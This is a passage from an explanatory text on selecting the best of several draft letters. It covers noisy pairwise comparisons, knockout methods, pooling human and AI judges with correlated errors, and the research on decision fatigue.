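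The tenant can also stop a match early. When p is 30 percent, each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the letter it picks by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Once one letter leads by five wins, the odds that it is better are 69 to 1. Reaching that lead takes 12 comparisons on average, while a majority vote needs 27 to be as accurate. A knockout that requires a lead of five in the first three rounds and six in the final finds the best letter 95 percent of the time and takes 185 comparisons on average.

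Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, worked out how few comparisons the best possible method needs on average:

$$N \approx \frac{n \ln(1/\delta)}{D}, \qquad D = (1-2p)\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Here n is the number of options and δ is the allowed failure rate. D is the average evidence from one comparison, on a logarithmic scale, and ln(1/δ) is roughly the evidence needed to rule out one option. For sixteen letters and a 5 percent failure rate, the formula gives about 140 comparisons when p is 30 percent and 590 when p is 40 percent.

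These figures are rough, because the formula becomes exact only as the list grows and the failure rate shrinks toward zero. The proof also gives a lower limit for lists of any length, (n − 1) ln(1/4δ)/D. The table compares the formula and this limit with the knockout that stops matches early, run with the smallest leads that give 95 percent success.

| Error rate (p) | Lower limit for any method | Formula for long lists | Knockout with early stopping |
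|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 58 | 74 |
| 30% | 71 | 141 | 185 |
| 40% | 298 | 591 | 806 |

The method that achieves the formula first finds the best option in a small random sample, then compares it carefully with every option outside the sample. It drops the options that lose, so most need only one careful comparison, and holds a final tournament among the few that win.

Even the efficient methods take a lot of a person's time. If the tenant rereads both letters for each comparison, at 75 seconds a letter, 185 comparisons take nearly eight hours.

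### When close letters are harder to tell apart

A single error rate is unrealistic, since people rarely confuse a very good letter with a very bad one. In the Thurstone model the error depends on the gap in quality. Let P be the chance of picking the better letter in one comparison. Over m comparisons, the better letter's share of wins varies around P with a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)/m). For a majority vote to be right 95 percent of the time, that share has to stay above one half, which takes about

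$$m \approx \frac{2.7\,P(1-P)}{(P-\tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

comparisons. For small gaps, P − ½ is proportional to the gap, so the number of comparisons is proportional to one over the gap squared. The table shows the result for the tenant's usual noise of 10 points.

| Gap in quality (points) | Chance of picking the better letter once | Comparisons needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 9 |
| 5 | 64% | 35 |
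| 2.5 | 57% | about 137 |
| 1 | 53% | about 850 |

The best two letters in a batch of sixteen are 4.8 points apart on average, but in about one batch in six they are less than a point apart. In those batches, a tenant who insists on the very best letter would need hundreds of comparisons to gain less than a point. If the top two letters are equally good, some methods never stop comparing them.

For this reason, Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, look for an option that is nearly the best, meaning one that would beat the best at least ½ − ε of the time, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to n ln(1/δ)/ε², so doubling the tolerance cuts that number to a quarter. If the tenant would accept any letter within five points of the best, no pair needs more than about 35 comparisons.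 For letters a point apart, this means about 35 comparisons instead of 850, at the risk of losing one point.

The tenant can save more time by giving up the 95 percent guarantee and aiming for a high average gain. Reading each of the sixteen letters four times and averaging the impressions takes 64 readings, or 80 minutes. This halves the noise and gives an average gain of 15.8 points, compared with 17.7 for someone who always finds the best letter.

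### Choosing pairs in advance or along the way

The methods described so far are adaptive, meaning that each answer helps decide which pair comes next. A housing charity that sends volunteers a printed questionnaire has to choose the pairs beforehand. Even if the volunteers make no errors and the charity only needs to find the best letter, the questionnaire must include all 120 pairs, because it has to compare the best letter with the second-best and nobody knows which two those are. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that with noise, the number of comparisons needed to find the best of n options grows roughly as n² when the pairs are fixed in advance and as n when they are chosen adaptively.

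A fixed questionnaire can be shorter if the error rate depends on the gap in quality between two letters, because how often a letter wins then shows how much better it is. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) examines which pairs to include. Comparing every letter with one reference letter is about as efficient as using all pairs. Comparing them in a chain, first with second, second with third and so on, is much less efficient because errors build up along the chain. In three tests with 140 online workers each, using all pairs generally gave the most accurate estimates and using a chain the least accurate.

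Falahatgar and colleagues' method is an adaptive knockout. For example, suppose a tenant is choosing among four letters worth 75, 65, 55 and 45 points, with the usual noise. The tenant allows a failure rate of 10 percent and sets ε at 0.25, which means accepting any letter within one just-noticeable difference (9.5 points) of the best, so only the 75-point letter qualifies.

1. The method pairs the letters at random. Suppose the 75-point letter meets the 45-point one, and the 65-point letter meets the 55-point one.
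2. It gives the first round about a fifth of the tolerance and half of the allowed failure rate, and saves the rest for later rounds.
3. The tenant compares the first pair repeatedly. After each answer, the method calculates a margin of error for the share of wins, and it stops when the share is far enough from one half. If the 75-point letter wins every time, this takes 17 comparisons.
4. The second pair is closer. If the 65-point letter wins 76 percent of the time, as expected, the match takes about 66 comparisons. A pair that is still undecided after 693 goes to whichever letter has more wins.
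5. In the final, the 75-point letter meets the 65-point one under a stricter standard and wins after about 76 comparisons.

The method needs about 160 comparisons for four letters. Someone who knew that neighboring letters were ten points apart could use nine comparisons per match, or 27 in all, and succeed 96 percent of the time. The method needs more because its guarantee must hold whatever the gaps are. Falahatgar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor, but a factor of six matters a great deal to a person who has to read the letters. The tenant can use the early stopping and the tolerance without the full guarantee.

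A more recent improvement deals with rivals that nearly tie with the best option. The usual guarantee adds up one over the squared margin for each rival, so a single near-tie can account for most of the total. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, assume only that one option beats each of the others more than half the time. They observe that the best option can be identified by showing that each of the others loses to some option, not necessarily the best one.

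Suppose an AI assistant writes a friendly letter, a stern letter, and a copy of the stern letter with a wrong date corrected. The friendly letter beats the original stern letter only 62 percent of the time because they are so different, while the corrected copy beats it 90 percent of the time. Ruling out the original takes about 45 comparisons with the friendly letter but only three with the corrected copy. The friendly letter and the corrected copy still need to be compared with each other.

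This shortcut does not help in the simplest Thurstone model, where the best letter is always every other letter's strongest opponent. It could help when people make the comparisons, because they often find similar texts easier to compare than very different ones. Finding the strong opponents also takes comparisons, although the tenant can often see which letters are near-copies. Some comparisons may take more effort than others, for example when the letters are longer, and *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* develops a method that accounts for such differences.

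### When repeated answers are not independent

Most of these counts assume that each repeated comparison is a fresh judgment. A tenant who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it. If so, 29 comparisons provide no more information than one, and the knockout's success rate falls back to 24 percent.

Partial memory can do almost as much damage. Suppose the tenant repeats the first answer from memory half the time and otherwise judges afresh, with a 30 percent error rate. If the first answer was wrong, only 35 percent of the later ones will be right, so a long series of repeats will confirm the mistake. At that error rate, repetition removes the error only if the tenant answers from memory less than 29 percent of the time. Waiting a few days between repeats should help, and asking different people can too.

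Rereading does not remove stable error, even when the tenant remembers nothing. With 10 points of noise and 10 points of stable error, unlimited rereading increases the gain from choosing among sixteen letters by only 2.3 points, from 10.2 to 12.5.

Other methods compare each pair at most once. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) assumes that a person always judges correctly between options that differ by more than some threshold, but may give any answer for closer ones. If the tenant's threshold is 10 points, a single knockout tournament can lose up to 10 points in each of its four rounds, so the winner of sixteen letters may be 40 points worse than the best.

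Comparing all 120 pairs and choosing the letter with the most wins guarantees a letter at most 20 points below the best. The best letter beats any letter more than 20 points below it, and also beats everything that letter beats, so that letter cannot have the most wins. Ajtai and colleagues prove that no method without random choices can guarantee a smaller loss, because the answers may form a cycle. They also give a method that has the same guarantee and needs at most 2n^1.5 comparisons for n letters. For a hundred letters, that is at most 2,000 comparisons instead of 4,950. For sixteen, the limit is 128, so comparing all 120 pairs is no worse.

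A random method does much better when the answers are fixed in advance, as they are for a tenant who always gives the same answer about the same pair. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2016) adapts quicksort, a standard sorting method. The tenant picks a letter at random, compares it with all the others, keeps only those that beat it, and repeats with the letters that remain. About half drop out each time, so sixteen letters take fewer than 32 comparisons on average, and the loss is still at most 20 points.

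This suits a person with a good memory, but 20 points is a large loss. Real judgments also have no sharp threshold, so a tenant who badly misreads one letter can lose more.

### Comparing letters or rating them

The tenant could instead rate each letter once and send the one with the highest score. This takes 16 readings and, with the usual noise, gains 12.5 points. A knockout with one comparison per match takes 30 readings if the tenant rereads both letters each time, and gains about 13 points. Rating every letter twice and averaging takes 32 readings and gains 14.4 points. At equal noise, ratings do better for about the same amount of reading because they show how far apart two letters are, while a choice shows only which one the tenant prefers. The knockout does as well if comparing letters directly reduces the noise by about a fifth.

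That depends on the task. In each of seven tasks, Shah and colleagues assigned 100 online workers either to compare items or to rate them, then turned the ratings into choices. Two of the tasks, taglines and search results, had no correct answer, so their error rate is how often workers disagreed.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when rating |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
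| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Taglines for a product | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |

Workers made fewer errors when comparing in six of the seven tasks, and they finished the comparison version faster in all seven. The reduction in errors was largest for circles and piano notes, which people can take in at once. It was small for spelling mistakes and absent for taglines, the two tasks most like judging letters. In the spelling task, errors fell from 42 to 40 percent. That corresponds to about a fifth less noise, which is roughly the break-even point, and it could be chance.

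Comparisons have a clearer advantage when several people judge the same items, because people use rating scales differently. Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five workers at a time in three of the tasks. In all three, comparisons produced rankings closer to the truth than ratings did, even for spelling mistakes, where the two methods had about the same error in the estimated values. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk add that one person's use of a scale can also change from day to day, so it is risky to compare a letter rated on Monday with one rated on Thursday.

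AI judges show a similar pattern. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), scales built from five AI models' comparisons of news items agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did.

In theory, the choice between the two formats matters less as the list grows. *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value- and Comparison-Model* (Cohen-Addad, Mallmann-Trenn and Mathieu, 2018) proves that when every answer has the same fixed error rate, finding the best option takes a number of questions proportional to the number of options in either format. Ratings have an advantage when a person needs the top several options and no two options are equally good. A tenant could therefore rate all sixteen letters in one sitting to find the best three or four, and compare those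 directly on another day.

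## Pooling several judges to select more reliably

The tenant could ask five volunteers at the housing charity to each rate all sixteen letters with the tenant's aims in mind, then send the letter with the highest average rating. If the volunteers err independently, some will overrate a letter that others underrate, and averaging will partly cancel the errors.

### The reliability of an average

Suppose each rating equals the letter's true quality, with spread s_q, plus an error with spread s_e that is independent of everyone else's. Averaging n ratings leaves the quality part unchanged but divides the variance of the error by n. The reliability of the average is therefore

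$$R_n = \frac{s_q^2}{s_q^2 + s_e^2/n}$$

For a single judge with reliability r, the same expression gives s_e² = s_q²(1 − r)/r. Substituting this leads to the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

If a single volunteer has a reliability of 0.4, pooling five volunteers raises it to 2/2.6, or 0.77. With no stable error, accuracy (the square root of reliability) rises from 0.63 to 0.88, and the gain from choosing among sixteen letters rises from 1.12 to 1.55 quality spreads, or from 11.2 to 15.5 points. One volunteer would need to read about 85 letters to gain as much. The total reading is similar, but five people can each finish in twenty minutes, while one person would need an hour and three-quarters.

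The first few extra judges help most. Pooling two volunteers' ratings gains 13.4 points, three gains 14.4 and ten gains 16.5, compared with 17.7 for a perfect chooser. A single-judge reliability of 0.4 is not unusually low, since *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports 0.49 to 0.55 for individual people rating AI responses. The formula gives a pooled reliability of 0.74 to 0.78 for three such people.

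### Majority votes

The volunteers could instead compare two letters and vote. Under the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785, a majority becomes more accurate as voters join, and approaches certainty, if every voter is right more than half the time and the votes are independent. Suppose three volunteers are each right 70 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78 percent of the time. With five volunteers this rises to 84 percent, and with nine to 90 percent. If each volunteer is right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time.

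Independence means that, for any given pair, one volunteer's mistake does not make another's more likely. Volunteers can fail to be independent even if they never speak to each other. Suppose one pair in five contains a bad letter that sounds impressively legal. Each volunteer judges 30 percent of those pairs correctly and 80 percent of the others, which still averages 70 percent. Three volunteers then reach 76 percent instead of 78, and a very large group levels off at 80 percent because it is nearly always wrong about the misleading pairs.

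### Errors that judges share

The same limit applies to average ratings. If s_c is the spread of the error that all judges have in common, and s_i is the spread of each judge's separate error, the accuracy of the average is

$$\rho_n = \frac{s_q}{\sqrt{s_q^2 + s_c^2 + s_i^2/n}}$$

Adding judges shrinks only the last term, so accuracy cannot exceed s_q/√(s_q² + s_c²). Suppose all three spreads are 10 points, and the shared error is a preference for legal-sounding letters. Choosing among sixteen letters, one volunteer gains 10.2 points and five gain 11.9, and adding more volunteers cannot raise the gain above 12.5.

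Another way to express the limit is to ask how many independent judges would do as well as n judges whose errors have an average correlation of c:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,c}$$

This number can never exceed 1/c. In the example c is 0.5, so even a thousand volunteers are worth less than two independent ones.

Agreement among the volunteers does not reveal the errors they share. Their ratings correlate at 0.67, so the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.91 for five volunteers' combined ratings. Someone who took that reliability as evidence of accuracy would expect a gain of 16.8 points instead of 11.9. The charity can look for shared errors by having a housing lawyer rate some of the letters too.

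Sun and Dance (2012) give an extreme case in *When Majority Voting Fails*. They paid online workers to translate five Chinese idioms, with 30 workers per idiom, and asked for the real meaning. The most common answer was never the one they counted as correct, usually because workers translated literally. For an idiom about attempting something beyond one's ability, 70 percent wrote "Like a dog fails to draw a tiger". They scored strictly, rejecting "Two birds with one stone" for an idiom about achieving two things at once.

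When Sun and Dance had workers repeatedly compare the existing translations of the dog-and-tiger idiom, the correct one won. People may recognize a good answer that few of them would write. But across four tasks, each tested with two, three and four answers at a time, workers favored the correct answer in only five of the twelve tests.

### When judges want different things

Averaging can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. If the volunteers rate the letters by their own tastes, the average measures what the group likes. Nordio, Tarable and colleagues (2015), in *Selecting the top-quality item through crowd scoring*, remark that a judge's skill can be meaningless when the task is to choose the best picture or give an opinion of a restaurant.

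Suppose the tenant and four neighbors each have the usual 10 points of noise, and the preferences of any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. The tenant gains 12.5 points by the tenant's own standard when choosing alone. The tenant gains only 11.8 when using the equal average of all five ratings, because the loss from mixing tastes is slightly larger than the gain from reducing noise. A more careful tenant, with an accuracy of 0.9, loses more by joining the same neighbors, dropping from 15.9 points to 12.1.

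Pooling also weakens the tenant's control directly. If the tenant raises a letter's rating by ten points, its average among five people rises by only two. The tenant can recover some control by giving their own rating more weight. In the example with the usual noise, the best weight is five times each neighbor's, which gains 13.5 points. The tenant could also ask the neighbors only about things everyone should agree on, such as whether a letter has the right dates, and judge the tone without them.

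A group's average preference can be very repeatable even when its members disagree. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 human judgments about where an advertisement should appear in an AI's answer. When the researchers split the conversations into random halves, the overall preferences for each position correlated at about 0.97 between the halves. Averages over so many judgments would be stable even if a large minority consistently wanted the opposite.

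### Ways of combining judgments

As with one person's judgments, ratings carry more information than choices. If two letters are ten points apart, a judge with the usual noise picks the better one 76 percent of the time. The mean of five such judges' ratings picks it 94 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five picks it 91 percent. About seven voters would match the five raters. Votes on more than two letters can also form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

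A vote is safer than averaging ratings when people sometimes make gross errors. One volunteer whose rating of a letter is off by 60 points moves the mean of five ratings by 12 points, but has only one vote. Taking the median rating is a compromise between the two.

Mean ratings can also mislead if each volunteer rates only some of the letters, since a letter that happens to get generous raters will look too good. In simulations, Nordio and colleagues found that estimating each judge's generosity and correcting for it reduced this error. They also got better results by collecting ratings in rounds and using most of the later ratings on the items ranked highest so far.

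Weighting judges by consistency helps if their consistency differs greatly. Suppose one volunteer has 5 points of noise and four others have 15. Averaging all five equally gains 15.1 points, less than the 15.8 gained by using the most consistent volunteer alone. Weighting each person by the inverse of their noise variance gains 16.3. But a consistent judge may have a large stable error, and a handful of repeated judgments gives only a rough estimate of anyone's noise. Equal weights are reasonable unless the differences are clear.

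Discussion before voting can remove an error that most of the group shares. If one volunteer points out that a letter wrongly admits to unpaid rent, everyone can lower their rating. Discussion can also create shared errors when a confident speaker persuades the others. If it raises the correlation between five people's errors from zero to 0.5, their pooled rating becomes only as reliable as that of about 1.7 independent judges.

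Some evidence suggests that discussion is often unnecessary. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) cites research in which pairs of people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Working together improved their performance about as much as statistically combining separate answers did.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which a clinician and an AI system each assessed a case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians working this way averaged 82 or 85 percent, depending on whose opinion came first, compared with 75 percent using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from the clinicians who worked with it. The exchange therefore helped clinicians, but the trial did not show that it produced better answers than the AI alone. Volunteers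 who want to discuss the letters should write down their ratings first, so that the charity still has independent judgments.

### One person judging more than once

A person can also average their own repeated judgments, which psychologists call the crowd within. In the original experiment, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight factual questions with percentage answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for a second, different guess either immediately or three weeks later. According to Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, averaging the two guesses cut the squared error of the first by 8 percent when the second was immediate and by 18 percent after three weeks. They repeated the experiment and found a benefit in both conditions.

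Carragher and Hancock compared averaging one person's repeated answers (the "crowd within") with averaging answers from different people. In their first experiment, 113 people judged the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session. They were right 81.8 percent of the time on the first attempt, and averaging each person's three answers raised this to 84.0 percent. Averaging one answer each from two people gave 84.9 percent, and from three people, 88.5 percent. Adding one other person's answer therefore improved accuracy slightly more than adding two more of one's own. Waiting a week between attempts made no clear difference, unlike in Vul and Pashler's experiment.

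Having one person judge repeatedly helps less than pooling several judges, because that person's stable error remains. The table shows the gain from choosing among sixteen letters when everyone has 10 points of each kind of error and different people's stable errors are unrelated.

| Judgments averaged | One person, repeatedly (points) | Different people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
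| 2 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 14.9 |

People whose answers vary little gain even less from repetition. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had seen. After practice with feedback, each person gave nearly the same answer every time, so averaging one person's answers did not help, but averaging across people still did.

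For choices of taste, one advantage of the crowd within is that it doesn't mix in anyone else's preferences. With the usual noise and no stable error, a tenant who rates each letter twice gains 14.4 points, which is more than the tenant gains from any of the pools with the four neighbors whose tastes differ.

### Adding AI judges

The charity could afford to add dozens of AI judges, but they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected total of less than one if their errors had been independent. The models' majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, while independent judges were predicted to reach 94 percent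 on items of the same difficulty. The best single model did almost as well as the majority, and weighting the votes by each model's accuracy added 0.2 percentage points.

Two other studies use the same formula for the number of independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several groups of models on choosing the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check labels for online products.

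| AI judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 5 open models, each with 2 sets of instructions (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 3 leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading and 5 open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

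These numbers measure the judges' independence, not their accuracy. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models averaged 92 percent accuracy, and their majority vote reached 93 percent. It would have reached 98 percent if their errors had been independent. The mixed group of eleven contained more independent information but scored slightly lower, at 91.5 percent. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did better than the three leading models. In *SynthAVE* the full panel beat every individual judge, so correlated judges can still be worth combining.

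Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. The comparison favors people because a majority of people defined the correct answers, so an error that most people share would count as correct.

The first AI judge can add a lot to a human panel because AI systems and people often make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five older AI models, weighting each source by its past accuracy. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time.

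Adding AI judges can make scores less reliable if they outweigh the human judges. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, studied 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese, scored by two people and seven older models. They estimated that one person and two AI raters would be more reliable than three AI raters. But for essays that replied to an email, one person and two AI raters were less reliable than one person and one AI rater, because the second AI rater raised the AI share of the average from a half to two-thirds.

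Suppose each AI judge is as accurate as the tenant and makes errors unrelated to the tenant's, while the errors of any two AI judges have a correlation of 0.5. Adding one AI judge raises the tenant's gain from 12.5 points to 14.4. Adding nine AI judges instead and averaging all ten ratings equally raises it only to 14.6. Averaging the nine AI ratings first, then giving that average the same weight as the tenant's own rating, raises it to 15.0.

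This assumes that the AI judges measure what the tenant wants. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests leaving out an AI judge if its squared correlation with human ratings is below 0.2. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), one AI judge's correlation with the average rating of three people was 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for an outreach task and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. The squares are 0.33, 0.03 and 0.02, so the judge would meet the threshold only for image generation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) is more permissive. It finds that even a judge that predicts human ratings modestly well reduces the number of human reviews needed, though a poor predictor reduces it only slightly.

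AI judges can also share a bias that people lack. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with two independent clinicians on 50 medical answers. One clinician approved 52 percent of the answers and the other 70 percent, while all four AI judges approved more than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Part of that gap reflects the disagreement between the clinicians. In the advertising study, eight leading models had systematically different preferences from people, and even the most consistent ones reversed about a quarter of their choices when the order of the two answers was switched. Before relying on AI judges, the charity should compare their ratings with its clients' ratings on a sample of letters, and show the judges each pair in both orders.

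## Deciding how many selections to ask of one person in a sitting

A tenant sends one letter, but an adviser at the housing charity might choose letters for twenty clients in an afternoon. Reading eight letters for each client, at 75 seconds a letter, takes three hours and twenty minutes. If the adviser's judgment gets worse during that time, the last clients get worse letters than the first.

Suppose the adviser's accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.5 over the afternoon. The gain from choosing among eight letters then falls from about 1.0 quality spreads to 0.7, or from 10.0 points to 7.1, which is slightly less than a fresh adviser would gain from choosing among four. The noise would have to rise by 70 percent, from 10.2 points to 17.3, for accuracy to fall this far. Most of the evidence on whether people tire this much comes from other kinds of decisions.

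### What decision fatigue is

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) describe it as a gradual shift toward decisions that take less mental effort.

An adviser's choices can change over an afternoon for reasons other than fatigue. Monotony can bore an adviser even when every choice is easy. Time pressure will make an adviser with five clients left and ten minutes until closing hurry, even if fresh. Practice can hide fatigue by improving choices. In Payne and colleagues' experiment with timed gambles, people chose better in the second half of the trials.

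People may also cut their effort for good reasons. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, treat fatigue as making thinking more effortful. In their model, a person weighs the benefit of more information against the effort of getting it. When getting it takes more effort, the person gathers less information and relies more on what they already believed.

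Suppose an adviser with the usual noise would at first give up half a point of quality to avoid reading a letter, and later a full point. By the reading rule for consideration sets, the adviser should then read four letters instead of eight. The gain falls from 10.1 points to 7.3, even though the adviser judges each letter as accurately as before. This may be sensible for the adviser, but the client bears the loss. An adviser who has learned that the assistant's letters are usually similar might also read fewer without being tired.

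### The parole study and its critics

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and took two food breaks, which divided the day into three sessions. They ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65 percent after a break.

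Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the status quo, which keeps the prisoner in prison. Refusing does seem to have been easier, since refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favorable rulings, and their written decisions were about half as long.

The size of the effect made some psychologists suspicious. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) cites Daniel Lakens's argument that if hunger affected people this strongly, society would fall into minor chaos every day just before noon.

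Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of the cases was not random. They interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, usually went last. Lawyers with several clients may also have presented their strongest cases first. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation, but, as Chatziathanasiou points out, they did not report whether it became smaller. They also denied that the order depended on the prison, but had data on this for only five of the 50 days.

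Even a judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern. Favorable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session mostly with refusals. The postponed case then comes first in the next session, which raises the rate of favorable rulings there. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) simulated a judge who works this way and rules favorably 36 percent of the time overall. The favorable rate fell steeply within each session, much as it did in the real data.

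The original analysis also left out the last 5 percent of cases in each session, which made the drop steeper. Even when Glöckner simulated a judge who could not estimate how long the next case would take, this omission and a slight tendency for consecutive rulings to match produced a drop of roughly 15 percent.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) reports new data from the same parole system, collected later by a team that included two of the original researchers. Across 804 rulings, the share of favorable rulings fell from about 60 percent to about 30 percent as a session went on. If judges were saving long cases for after the break, early cases should have been longer than late ones, but the team found no clear difference. The decline shrank but remained large when they removed the last three cases of each session. Prisoners with lawyers tended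 to appear earlier, but the team concluded from several checks that this did not explain the decline.

The newer data make a real decline more plausible, though a much smaller one than the famous figures suggest. The parole studies measure how often judges chose the default, and they provide little evidence about selector accuracy because nobody knows which rulings were correct. An adviser choosing among eight letters has no default unless the screen provides one, for example by marking a letter as recommended.

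### Ego depletion

Researchers have often explained decision fatigue with ego depletion, a theory from 1998 that self-control draws on a limited resource. In a typical experiment, some people do a task that requires self-control and others do an easier version. Everyone then does a second self-control task, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse on it.

An early meta-analysis supported the theory, finding an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, but a later analysis that corrected for bias in small studies found an effect close to zero, as Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recount in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*. With an effect of 0.62, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the other group 67 percent of the time.

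*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) tested the theory with 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. The effect was 0.04, not significantly different from zero. Dang (2016), in a commentary with the same title, objected that the first task may have been too weak. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every letter "e" and then had to resist the habit under more complicated rules. The replication used the complicated rules without first building the habit.

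Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to answer such objections by having experts in the field propose the tasks. They tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Some participants crossed out letters and then worked on unsolvable puzzles, while others wrote a story and then answered estimation questions. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, again not significantly different from zero. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen non-depleted person 52 percent of the time.

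The planned analysis excluded 30 percent of the participants for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the study does not settle whether ego depletion exists.

None of these tasks involved choosing among options, and all were much shorter than an afternoon of reading letters. The replications weaken a popular explanation of decision fatigue, but people could still tire for other reasons.

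### Nurses, analysts, car buyers and voters

Andersson and colleagues ran a stronger test on a Swedish telephone health service, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-level scale. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for the caller's type of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent to be safe.

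In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift and nurses starting an afternoon shift take calls from the same pool of patients. The morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls on average, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and handled about four. The researchers also compared busy runs of calls before and after breaks. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

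In an earlier dataset, the same researchers had compared calls by time of day and found a pattern that looked like decision fatigue. They distrusted it because different kinds of patients call at different times. Many earlier studies relied on such comparisons, so some of their results may also reflect differences between cases rather than fatigue.

The nurses' task is closer to the adviser's than a parole ruling is, because nurses choose among five ratings. But the study tested whether tired nurses would give their usual rating more often, not whether their ratings would become noisier. If fatigue only made ratings more random, nurses would give their usual rating less often. The result is therefore good evidence that these nurses did not fall back on habit, but weaker evidence that their judgments stayed equally accurate.

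Financial forecasts can be checked for accuracy because companies later publish their actual earnings. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including one on 605,835 analysts' forecasts. Analysts were less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb when they had already issued many forecasts that day. This is direct evidence of worse judgment, but fatigue may not be the only cause, because analysts may also leave the companies they know least until last.

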